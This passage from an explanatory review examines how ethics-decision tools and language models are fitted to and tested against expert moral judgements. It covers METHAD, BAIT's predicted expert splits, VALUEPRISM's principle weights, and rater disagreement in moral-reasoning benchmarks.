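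Meier considers it difficult to compare METHAD with a chatbot numerically, because METHAD takes numbers and returns a number, while a chatbot takes a description and returns an argument, often without a definite recommendation. Users can inspect METHAD's weights but get no arguments from it, and a chatbot's arguments may not reflect how it produced its answer. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite numerical verdict and a verbal justification. Until one exists and is much more accurate, he would use METHAD and chatbots for teaching and leave real decisions to humans.

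### Leaving out justice, and other objections

METHAD uses three of the four standard principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. The fourth is justice, which requires a fair distribution of medical resources. Meier and colleagues left it out because libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories define fairness differently, and national health systems follow different theories. This is similar to how the Andersons removed disputed cases. Without the justice principle, METHAD's users have to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

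In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reject leaving justice out of the model. They argue that social and economic conditions are inseparable from every other factor in a medical decision, and cite unequal access to intensive care and vaccines during the pandemic. A model that omits justice gives advice as if fairness made no difference, so it is not neutral between theories of justice. Including justice would still require someone to choose a theory, or to keep several and report where they conflict.

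Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suspect that METHAD is biased towards treatment. They think it gives consequences too much influence because it considers outcomes under two principles, doing good and avoiding harm, and leaves out fairness. They also object that the output has no neutral midpoint, since 0.5 counts as approval. An output of exactly 0.5 must be very rare, so this rule can hardly matter. The more serious problem is that 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite recommendations, though Meier and colleagues point out that users see the number, which can alert them to borderline cases.

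Coin and Dubljević add that many of the inputs are subjective, so two users could enter different values for the same patient and get different advice. The same concern applies to the training data, because Meier's team scored each case's inputs when it entered the label, and people who know the verdict may score the facts to support it.

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training includes scans on which doctors missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. METHAD learns only from committees' verdicts, so the commentators think it could at best emulate the committees. This is slightly too pessimistic, since a fitted model can filter out some of a judge's random error, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did. Demaree-Cotton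 and colleagues accept that a model trained on many committees would probably be better than any single committee. That would require several verdicts on similar cases, and METHAD's dataset is too small and varied to provide many.

The project page for *METHAD* lists 26 published responses. Its designers replied to some of them in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the reply separates criticisms of how they developed METHAD from the general question of whether anyone should use such a system. Their original article ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future, but suggested that machines might one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as emergencies with too many decisions for people to handle. Rahimzadeh and colleagues doubt that this will happen. The debate contains far more argument than data. Of the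 44 publications covered by the systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, only one was based on empirical research.

### What a single label hides

METHAD's 75% agreement is hard to interpret because nobody measured how often committees would agree with one another on these cases. If committees would split three to one on every case, the agreement ceiling would be about 75%, and METHAD would already have reached it. If all committees would agree on every case, the ceiling would be 100%, and METHAD would be wrong on one case in four. We can't distinguish these possibilities with only one label per case.

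The same uncertainty affects the results for each type of case. METHAD did poorly on cases about futile treatment and the beginning of life, where committees might well disagree. The labels for those cases may be close to arbitrary, the model may be missing something important, or the low scores may be due to chance, given how few cases there were.

It is also unclear whose judgement the model reproduces. The stated aim was to imitate ethics committees, but Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, say that the model approximates the answers of their own team of ethicists. The team's prediction of what committees would decide could be wrong, and it hides any disagreement within the team or between committees. The graded labels don't reveal this disagreement either, because a label of 0.6 means mild support for treatment,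 not that 60% of committees were in favour.

Choosing only agreed cases also makes the test easier. The five hospital doctors were unanimous only on cases A and D. If a designer kept just those two, the model would score 100% with any weight on harm between a third and three times the weight on objection. The discarded cases, B and C, would narrow that range. Models that match the doctors perfectly on A and D can still give very different advice on B and C.

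Demaree-Cotton and colleagues make a similar point about METHAD, which they say was trained on "rather obvious ethical decisions". It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery is likely to save the patient's life, but much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. A trade-off that is acceptable in the first kind of case may not be in the second. For the harder cases, they suggest that a program could show which weights would lead to continuing treatment and which to stopping it, instead of choosing one answer.

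The Andersons' policy of keeping machines out of disputed cases is sensible, but a machine can follow it only if it can recognise a disputed case. GenEth could not do this, and its answers matched only half of the outside ethicists on the six questions that divided them evenly. METHAD's outputs near 0.5 are not a reliable sign of dispute, because the model never learned which cases committees disagree about. An output of 0.5 might mean that committees are split, that two strong considerations cancel out, or that the case is unlike anything in the training data. As a partial remedy, Anderson and Anderson suggest attaching a degree of certainty to each clause of a rule, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the cases it came from. This would require designers to keep the votes on every case, including the ones they now leave out.

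## Models that predict how a panel divides

A designer who keeps the votes can fit the model to the split, so that it predicts "70% of experts would treat" instead of "treat". The standard tool is the logit choice model, which economists use to forecast what consumers and travellers will choose.

### From weighted features to a predicted share

Like the military model, the logit model gives each option a weighted total. Call the totals V_A and V_B. The model then adds a random term, ε, to each total, to stand for everything that affects an expert's choice but is not among the listed features. An expert chooses A if

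V_A + ε_A > V_B + ε_B,

or in other words if ε_B − ε_A is smaller than V_A − V_B. The predicted share for A is the probability that this happens. The usual assumption is that the random terms are independent and follow a slightly lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic curve, which gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. With three or more options, each option's share is its e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the options.

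Suppose the hospital's designers fit such a model and get a weight of 0.65 for harm and 0.55 for objection. For a patient with a harm score of 3 and an objection score of 2, the total for treating is 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 and the total for not treating is 0.55 × 2 = 1.10. The difference is 0.85, and e^0.85 is about 2.34, so the model predicts that 2.34 doctors would treat for every one who would not, a split of about 70% to 30%.

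The fitting program maximises the log-probability of the votes. A case where k of n experts chose A contributes k ln P(A) + (n − k) ln P(B) to this total. In the military survey only the order of the weights affected the score, but here their sizes matter too. Doubling both weights would raise the predicted share from 70% to 85%, and we could check whether that was too high by comparing it with the votes.

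A weight grows if the feature matters more to the experts or if the experts answer more uniformly. If all of one group's weights are larger than another's, the experts in the first group may simply agree with each other more.

### BAIT and the premature babies

The most developed system of this kind in medicine is BAIT (Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology), from Councyl, a start-up linked to Delft University of Technology. The paper *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) applied it to necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the intestines of very premature babies. Some of these babies will die without surgery, but up to half die during or soon after it, and most survivors have lasting problems. Doctors have to advise the parents whether to choose surgery or comfort care.

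Two surgeons and two neonatologists listed 14 relevant factors, including birth weight, the brain scan and the parents' wishes. The researchers combined these into 35 imaginary patients, chosen to make each answer as informative as possible about the factors' weights. Fifteen experts said whether they would recommend surgery for each patient. A doctor who enters a new patient's details into the fitted model gets a statement such as "the probability that a randomly chosen expert from the group would recommend surgery is 18%", with colours showing which factors raised or lowered the figure.

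van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, repeated the experiment across the Netherlands. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a version for adults in intensive care, where the options were to continue life support, continue for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

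| Study | Experts | Cases per expert | Fit (McFadden's ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten Broeke and colleagues | 15, from one hospital | 35 | 0.32 |
| van Varsseveld and colleagues | 62 of 109 invited | 35 | 0.27 |
| Thoral and colleagues | 36 of 75 invited, from two hospitals | 25 | 0.25 |

McFadden's ρ² measures how much better a model predicts the answers than random guessing. In the first study, the model gave the experts' answers an average probability of about 63% (geometric mean), compared with 50% for random guessing. Researchers in this field regard a ρ² of 0.2 to 0.4 as a good fit. A divided panel keeps ρ² low however good the model is. If every case split 70/30, a model that predicted every split exactly would score only 0.12.

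The gap between predicted and observed shares is easier to interpret. It averaged 4.5 percentage points in the first study, but a close fit was easier to achieve because the model had 22 adjustable numbers with which to match 35 shares. A simple binomial calculation suggests that shares based on fifteen votes would typically differ from those of a larger group by about seven points, so a model that gets within 4.5 has probably fitted some of the chance variation. The national model had only 15 adjustable numbers and missed by 5.8 points on average, when chance alone would account for about four. This is better evidence that a few weights can describe how a profession divides, although this model was also tested on the same answers used to fit it.

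The brain scan had the largest weight, 1.40 for each step from "poor" to "intermediate" to "good" prognosis. If experts were evenly split, one step up on the scan would raise the predicted share recommending surgery to 80%. Surgeons recommended surgery in 62% of cases and neonatologists in 57%, and the two groups' weights differed significantly only for the stability of the baby's circulation. Among the four largest centres, the rate of recommending surgery ranged from 53% to 63%. The "share of experts" in BAIT's output therefore depends on which experts took part.

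In the intensive-care study, the patient's age and values mattered most. The two hospitals did not differ significantly, but qualified specialists and trainees did, mainly because trainees gave frailty more weight. However, there were only ten trainees, and nearly all their weights were larger, so part of the difference may be that they answered more uniformly.

### Testing BAIT on real patients

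*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) compared BAIT's output with decisions that doctors and parents had already made. The researchers selected 40 babies treated in Groningen between 2012 and 2022, half of whom had surgery and half comfort care. Four senior doctors entered the details from the records. The researchers ran one model fitted to 17 experts from the same hospital and another fitted to all 62 in the national study.

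| | Hospital model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted support for surgery, babies who had surgery | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Median predicted support for surgery, babies who had comfort care | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| Cutoff for counting the output as advice to operate | 76% | 89% |
| Decisions matched at that cutoff | 85% | 80% |

Both models clearly separated the two groups. But the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same 40 babies, so the agreement rates are probably too high. The cutoffs are also far from a simple majority. The national model predicted majority support for surgery in at least 15 of the 20 babies who received comfort care, so a 50% cutoff would have matched at most 25 of the 40 decisions.

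This doesn't prove that the predicted shares are wrong. If 70% of experts would operate on a certain kind of patient, three in ten such patients may well get comfort care. The sample also exaggerates the problem, because the researchers took equal numbers of surgery and comfort care patients when surgery had been over three times as common. Comparing one decision per patient with a predicted percentage can only show that patients with higher percentages had surgery more often. To test the shares themselves, the researchers would have had to show each real patient's case to many experts and count how many would operate.

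Five babies received comfort care although the national model, the hospital model or both recommended surgery. In three of these cases the parents had preferred comfort care, so parents' wishes seem to have counted for more in the actual decisions than in the experiment. In a fourth, doctors did not operate on a baby of under 500 grams with severe, persistent sepsis, which was not one of the 14 factors. Verhoeven and colleagues add that a mismatch does not necessarily mean the model was wrong, since there is no gold standard for the right decision.

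### VALUEPRISM: 50 dilemmas and 25 physicians

BAIT's weights apply to a single medical decision. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wanted weights that would hold across many kinds of decision. Their method, VALUEPRISM, uses 50 clinical dilemmas and a logit model to infer how much a decision-maker prioritises each of the four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

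A language model drafted the dilemmas from published cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60. Each of the remaining 50 offers two medically reasonable options. Each option is tagged +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 for one on which it is neutral, and neither option is allowed to be better on every principle. In one case, a psychiatrist must choose between discharging a patient and holding the patient involuntarily, which promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

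Twenty-five American physicians, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, answered all 50 cases without seeing the tags. In 24 cases neither option had more than 70% support, and the median case split about 18 to 7. Two physicians gave the same answer about 62% of the time (Fleiss' kappa = 0.244). No single set of answers could have matched more than about 76% of the physicians' choices.

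The fitting equation is

ln [p / (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

where p is the share choosing the first option, each Δ is the first option's tag minus the second option's tag for one principle, and each w is that principle's weight. There is no constant term, because the order of the options was random. The researchers then convert the weights into a "value profile" that adds up to 100%. A principle's percentage is e^(w/0.262) divided by the sum of that quantity over all four principles. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

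| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Lowest individual physician | 16.7% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Highest individual physician | 81.3% | 63.7% | 38.3% | 40.6% |

The percentages make the differences between principles look more decisive than they are. Autonomy's figure is over three times that of justice, but the conversion preserves only the differences between weights, and these two differ by 0.32. If one option promoted autonomy, the other promoted justice, and nothing else was at stake, the pooled weights would predict a split of just 58% to 42%. For the psychiatric case, if discharge has the opposite effect to the hold on all four principles, the weights predict that 46% would choose the hold, and the physicians were indeed sharply divided.

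The pooled profile also describes few of the individual physicians. Of the 25, 12 ranked autonomy first, 11 beneficence, one nonmaleficence and one justice. Only three ranked all four principles in the pooled order.

### Language models answer almost identically each time

If a language model had learned how physicians divide on a question, a designer might estimate the split by asking the model that question many times. Chandak and colleagues tested this with 12 leading language models in January 2026. They gave each model each case ten times, at a setting that allows the answers to vary, and asked it to respond as an experienced physician.

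For the typical language model, at least nine of the ten answers were the same in 82% of cases. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians; the correlation between the two kinds of variation averaged −0.005 and was never above 0.29. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose one option, the models still did so about 99% of the time. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even more uniform in July 2026, with near-identical answers in 46 of the 50 cases. In six cases, it recommended a different option from its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

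The models answered consistently even though their written explanations usually covered the principles on both sides before favoring one. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of answers, while reversing its ethically important facts, such as which treatment the patient wanted, changed 23%.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the distance of the pooled physician profile that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy only 6–13%. A language model can therefore resemble one opinionated physician but not a panel. Patients who dislike one physician's priorities can seek a second opinion, but everyone who consults the same language model is likely to get the same answer. Asking several models would produce more variety, since their profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. It is not known whether the models would split on the same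 cases as physicians and in similar proportions.

### Disagreement about the inputs

Everything so far takes the description of each case as given. But experts also disagree about how to describe a case, for example whether an option "violates justice" or whether a brain scan shows an "intermediate" prognosis.

Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the 50 cases again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.527. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought a principle was relevant and the other chose "neutral", and in the rest they gave opposite tags. All eight had helped build or approve the cases, so physicians new to the cases might agree less.

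The researchers then replaced an original tag wherever most of the new taggers preferred a different one, which changed only 38 of the 400 tags. When they refitted the weights to the same choices, the top principle stayed the same for 6 of the 12 language models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2. The weights are sensitive because the method infers priorities from the tags on the chosen options. If an option's tag changes from promoting autonomy to neutral, votes for it no longer count as evidence that the voter values autonomy. Comparisons between language models and physicians were more stable, because new tags shift both sets of weights. The models closest to the physicians remained closest, and three of the four outliers remained furthest away.

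BAIT has the same problem when it is used. Its designers deliberately left factors such as the brain scan to the doctor's judgement, because that is how doctors think about them. If one doctor calls a scan "intermediate" and a colleague calls it "good", the national model's prediction of how many experts would operate may be 50% for the first doctor and 80% for the second. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that raters may interpret the factors differently, and plan to study how much. In their test, only one doctor entered the data for each baby, and that doctor might already have known how the baby fared.

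### One set of weights, or several

Fitting one pooled set of weights to the hospital's two camps gave a model that described no doctor. In a logit model, the predicted splits can also be wrong. Suppose the harm-first camp (3 × harm − 1 × objection) makes up 60% of the doctors and the wishes-first camp (1 × harm − 3 × objection) the other 40%. The logit formula gives these shares in favour of treatment:

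| Harm | Objection | Harm-first doctors | Wishes-first doctors | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 5% | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% | 0% | 57% |

The panel is almost unanimous in the first case and splits about 60/40 in all the others. No single pair of weights can reproduce this, because weights large enough to predict 98% in the first case make the predictions for the other cases differ too much to all stay near 60%.

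Fitting each expert separately avoids the problem but needs many answers from each one. VALUEPRISM estimated four weights for each of 25 physicians from 50 yes-or-no answers, and for 14 of them the weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal. Some of the apparent variation between physicians must be random error.

A hierarchical model pulls each expert's weights towards the group's average. When Chandak and colleagues fitted one to the same votes, the physicians' average profile gave autonomy 55.8%, up from 43.7% in the pooled fit, and justice 5.0%, down from 12.9%. A prediction made from the experts' average weights can differ from the average of their votes. In the second row of the table above, the camps' weighted differences are 7 and −3, which average 3 across the panel. With a difference of 3, the logit formula predicts that 95% of doctors would treat, when the true share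 is 62%. A designer who wants the panel's split from a hierarchical model should therefore calculate each expert's probability and then average the probabilities.

Latent-class models assume that the panel consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own weights. The fit estimates the weights, the size of each group and the probability that each expert belongs to it. The predicted share is the average of the groups' logit shares, weighted by group size, which is how the last column of the table was calculated. This suits a panel with real camps, because the estimates show how large each camp is and what it cares about. However, the designer has to choose the number of groups, and a smooth range of opinion can look like two or three camps when there are few raters. For example, sixteen of the VALUEPRISM physicians had autonomy scores between 17% and 37%, and the other nine had scores between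 48% and 81%. That gap could separate two schools of thought, or it could be due to noise in the 25 estimates.

Martins Martinho (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, uses a latent-class model to equip a machine with moral uncertainty. Treating the model's group sizes as degrees of moral confidence assumes that a view held by 40% of people has a 40% chance of being right, and people's choices provide no evidence for this.

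### From a predicted split to a decision

ten Broeke and colleagues distinguish what experts *would* do, which BAIT predicts, from what a doctor *should* do, which is the business of guidelines. van Varsseveld and colleagues likewise say that the method does not dictate which choice is "the best". Still, a doctor who sees "70% would operate" has to do something with the number, and any fixed rule for doing so is an ethical choice. Following the majority means that the 30% never prevail. Operating on a random 70% of such babies would reproduce the profession's disagreement, but would leave each baby's treatment to a lottery. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, describes a third approach, in which users set a threshold such as 80% in advance. Verhoeven and colleagues noticed that even their cutoff raised this issue. A low one favours operating on babies who might do well, and a high one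 favours sparing babies a poor quality of life. They settled on the point where the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, which is itself a judgement that both are equally bad.

Freedman and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to lay people's choices between imaginary kidney patients, and used the scores to break ties in an algorithm that matches donors with recipients. Other things being equal, the higher-scoring patient gets the kidney, whether the respondents favoured that patient narrowly or overwhelmingly. The result hides how divided the respondents were, which BAIT at least shows its users.

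A forced choice can also hide that some raters have no preference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants deciding who should get a kidney could flip a coin instead, and many may have done so because they thought it was fair. The physicians in VALUEPRISM and the experts in the Dutch surgery studies had no such option. An even split in their answers might mean that two camps are firmly opposed, or that most of them think either choice is acceptable.

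Showing users the split may reinforce majority opinion. Thoral and colleagues warn of this risk with BAIT, and urge physicians to keep considering minority views. The risk would grow if the system learned from its users' later decisions, as Yildiz says it can. Doctors who defer to a 70% majority would add to that majority in the next round of fitting, and the predicted share could rise towards 100% even if nobody had offered a new argument.

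The minority's reasons deserve attention, and a percentage leaves them out. Suppose 30% of experts would operate on a baby. They may read the brain scan more optimistically than the others, in which case a second scan might resolve the disagreement. They may give more weight to the parents' wishes, in which case the other 70% could be asked to reconsider how much weight they give them. Or they may have overestimated how many babies survive the operation, in which case their support is no reason to operate.

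## Language models tested against expert and lay moral judgements

A language model can give reasons for its verdict, unlike a model that outputs only a percentage, so people can grade both the reasons and the verdict. Most tests have graded only the verdict, and the best-known early system gave little explanation beyond its verdicts.

### Delphi and the average opinion

Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi in 2021, after training it on 1.7 million crowd judgements of short descriptions, including the pairs of actions from *Scruples*. Given "killing a bear to please your child", Delphi outputs "It's bad".

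Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that such a model can at best reproduce what the people who supplied its data thought at the time. In the source datasets that report demographics, these people are overwhelmingly white and American. Talat and colleagues also argue that a program that answers "It's wrong" makes a moral judgement, whatever its designers intended. They therefore dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think. They add that averaging opinions cannot replace the debate through which people revise them.

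In their 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. This is a modest claim for a fitted model, but it does not change the answer the user sees.

Later tests still rely heavily on verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference answer. 33 asked for a justification, and only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

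### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it means when a language model's moral verdict matches people's. The study used 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions. Seven language models answered the items, as did three people per item from a pool of five. On 300 of the items, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. The three leading models matched the majority verdict 88–89% of the time.

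One item asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth. The driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. A model that rejects the excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that mentions no crime. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

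The table compares the reasons people and models chose. Where raters could pick several principles, overlap is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
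| Main fault or merit of an excuse (agreement) | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Reason in justice cases (agreement) | 73% | 65% | 76% |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that matching verdicts do not show shared moral grounds. Their figures support this for people as well as models. Two people gave the same verdict 88% of the time but shared far fewer reasons, partly because a list of ten principles offers more ways to differ than a question with two answers. A model's reasons were only slightly further from a person's than another person's were.

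The models lean the same way in their judgements, so consulting a second leading model would do little to correct the first. For excuses, the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, whereas people's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38%.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 yes-or-no dilemmas in medical ethics. It set no correct answers, so it measures only how far the models agree. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer 79% of the time (Fleiss' kappa = 0.55). One small model, Llama-3-8B, caused much of the disagreement. It endorsed 17% of the proposed actions, compared with 39–44% for the others, and gave the minority answer in 13 of the 19 cases that split four to one. The published counts imply that the other four models agreed with one another 86–88%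 of the time.

Here too, the models could give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' justifications in seven of the cases where every model said no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. The models mostly repeated their answers over three runs, as they did in the VALUEPRISM study. They also reported high confidence, but nobody could check whether it was well calibrated. The cases had a median length of only 18 words, and the team that wrote them included no trained ethicist.

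### Criteria instead of verdicts

A designer who can learn so little from verdicts can grade the reasoning directly. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list and could change it. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weights determine the score. Designers can use this method to score arguments, which Meier found hard to compare with the single number METHAD produces.

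Opposite verdicts can both score well under such a scheme. To test this, the designers had experts write good essays of about 500 words on both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets of essays had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. The criteria could still favour one side in some dilemmas and the other side in others, since these biases could cancel out in the averages.

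Both scores are also surprisingly far below the maximum of 1, given that experts wrote these essays to be good. Length must explain part of the shortfall, because 500 words leave little room for more than 20 points. But we would also expect low scores if one expert's list of essentials includes points that another competent expert would leave out.

Two experts who checked the same answers against the same criteria agreed well on whether each answer met each criterion (Cohen's kappa = 0.75). To find out whether experts agree on the criteria and their weights, the designers would need two experts to write separate lists for the same dilemma.

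Whether larger models appear to reason better about ethics also depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises length. The designers mainly graded the models' intermediate reasoning, and longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families before the designers adjusted the scores for length, but it came first in four of them afterwards.

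### Philosophers judged by lay people

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, wrote 12 new stories that mixed morally important facts with irrelevant details. They collected answers from six language models, 22 lay people and a group of professional philosophers. Each answer identified the relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. Then 586 lay assessors compared the answers in pairs on each of these five tasks. The study used no criteria list.

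The assessors did not significantly prefer the philosophers' answers to the lay people's on any task. Three models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap, with a Bradley–Terry coefficient of −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 41% of the time. In an earlier round with 12 published vignettes, which stated the relevant facts plainly, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any task. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

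The comparison was somewhat unfair to the philosophers. The researchers entered only the best human answer to each story, and they chose from five or six lay answers on average but only three from philosophers. The assessors may also have missed qualities that another philosopher would have valued.

The assessors also did not agree very closely. On average, 73% of the assessors for each comparison chose the more popular answer. With about eight assessors per comparison, random choices would have given 64%. A designer who replaces a divided panel with assessors like these to grade reasoning still has to deal with disagreement.

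### Settling disputes before fitting

Forum AI, a company that evaluates language models, tries to resolve disagreements before it fits anything. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe its procedure:

1. Senior experts explain their judgements in interviews, and an internal team turns the explanations into written standards.
2. Two other experts apply the standards independently to a set of answers.
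3. If they disagree about an answer, a senior expert decides the label. If they often disagree about a standard, the team rewrites it.
4. Some disputes reflect what the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a deep difference between reasonable experts. A larger group decides these, by majority vote if necessary.
5. Engineers adjust an automated judge until its labels match the final ones as closely as possible.

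The company tested this on how language models report the news, which involves some contested judgements but not moral advice. Two experts' agreement on whether answers were politically neutral, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. Their agreement on the direction of any political lean was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. The automated judge matched the final neutrality labels 86% of the time.

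If about half the answers were neutral, an alpha of 0.72 means that the two experts disagreed on roughly 14% of the 159 answers, or about 22. The automated judge was wrong on about the same share. Its overall score would be the same whether those errors fell mostly on the disputed answers or on clear cases where the experts agreed, so disputed and undisputed answers need separate scores.

The expert standards clearly improved agreement with the experts. For judging news sources, Goldfarb and colleagues compared their judge with two designed by AI coding agents, which had to guess the rules because they weren't given the standards. The expert-guided judge agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad (kappa = 0.79), while the other two scored 0.03 and 0.30.

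However, the agreement between experts depends on a rule that someone had to choose. Under Forum AI's standards, a model that refuses a user's request to argue for a political position fails on neutrality. An expert who considers refusal neutral could apply this rule perfectly and still think it wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about such definitions, and that a single label per answer hides ambiguity that may matter. They plan to mark ambiguous cases in future.

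### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) doubt that experts can settle their differences in this way. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that language models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists used a rubric with eight five-point scales, each with a written description of every score, and practised with it together for 90 minutes.

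The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and averaging all three ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The lowest figures were for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a model states its limits and recommends professional help.

| Mean rating (5 is best) | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
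|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. This pattern doesn't look like random error, which would have put A above C about as often as below.

In interviews after the ratings, the raters explained their scores. C gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a model cannot know how isolated its users are or what help they can get, so it must make its limits plain. A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

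Averaging these standards produces a third that neither psychiatrist holds, as with the hospital's two camps. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer from a model that is still slightly too directive. Psychiatrist A thought the answer was better than that, and psychiatrist C thought it was worse.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but alpha can also be negative simply because some raters are consistently stricter than others. If each psychiatrist had given every answer the same score, but a different score from the other two psychiatrists, alpha would have been about −0.5. The reliability of 0.09 is tiny but positive, which suggests that the three agreed slightly about which answers were better.

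Subtracting each psychiatrist's mean from their ratings would remove a constant difference between them, but it would also discard C's main judgement, that nearly all the answers were inadequate. C was also not harsh on every measure. C gave the highest harm scores, and in the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least potential harm. The article interprets these scores the other way and says that C saw the most.

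Jafari and colleagues give three reasons why more discussion would not help. Long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. One psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. And there may be no correct answer to find. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

These reasons are plausible, but the rubric may also explain part of the gap. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4 on boundaries, which is close to what C demanded, while A seems to have accepted something less explicit. A more precise rubric might therefore have brought their scores much closer without changing either psychiatrist's view of how a model should treat its users.

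The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States. They rated each answer once, so their random error cannot be measured. The study shows that trained experts can differ in a consistent direction even when they share a rubric, but larger panels are needed to estimate how often this happens.

### Where the disagreement goes

The experts in *MOREBENCH* agreed far more about whether an answer met a criterion than the psychiatrists did about boundaries. The two studies used different statistics and subjects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the form of the question probably affected agreement. *MOREBENCH* requires each criterion to cover a single, objective point, while the boundaries scale combines several points in one score.

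The designers could have divided that scale into two yes-or-no criteria: whether the answer recommends professional help, and whether it says that it comes from an AI. A and C would probably have agreed on both for almost every answer. An answer that meets only the first criterion earns 75% of the marks if that criterion has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, but 25% if the weights are reversed. A could reasonably defend the first set of weights and C the second.

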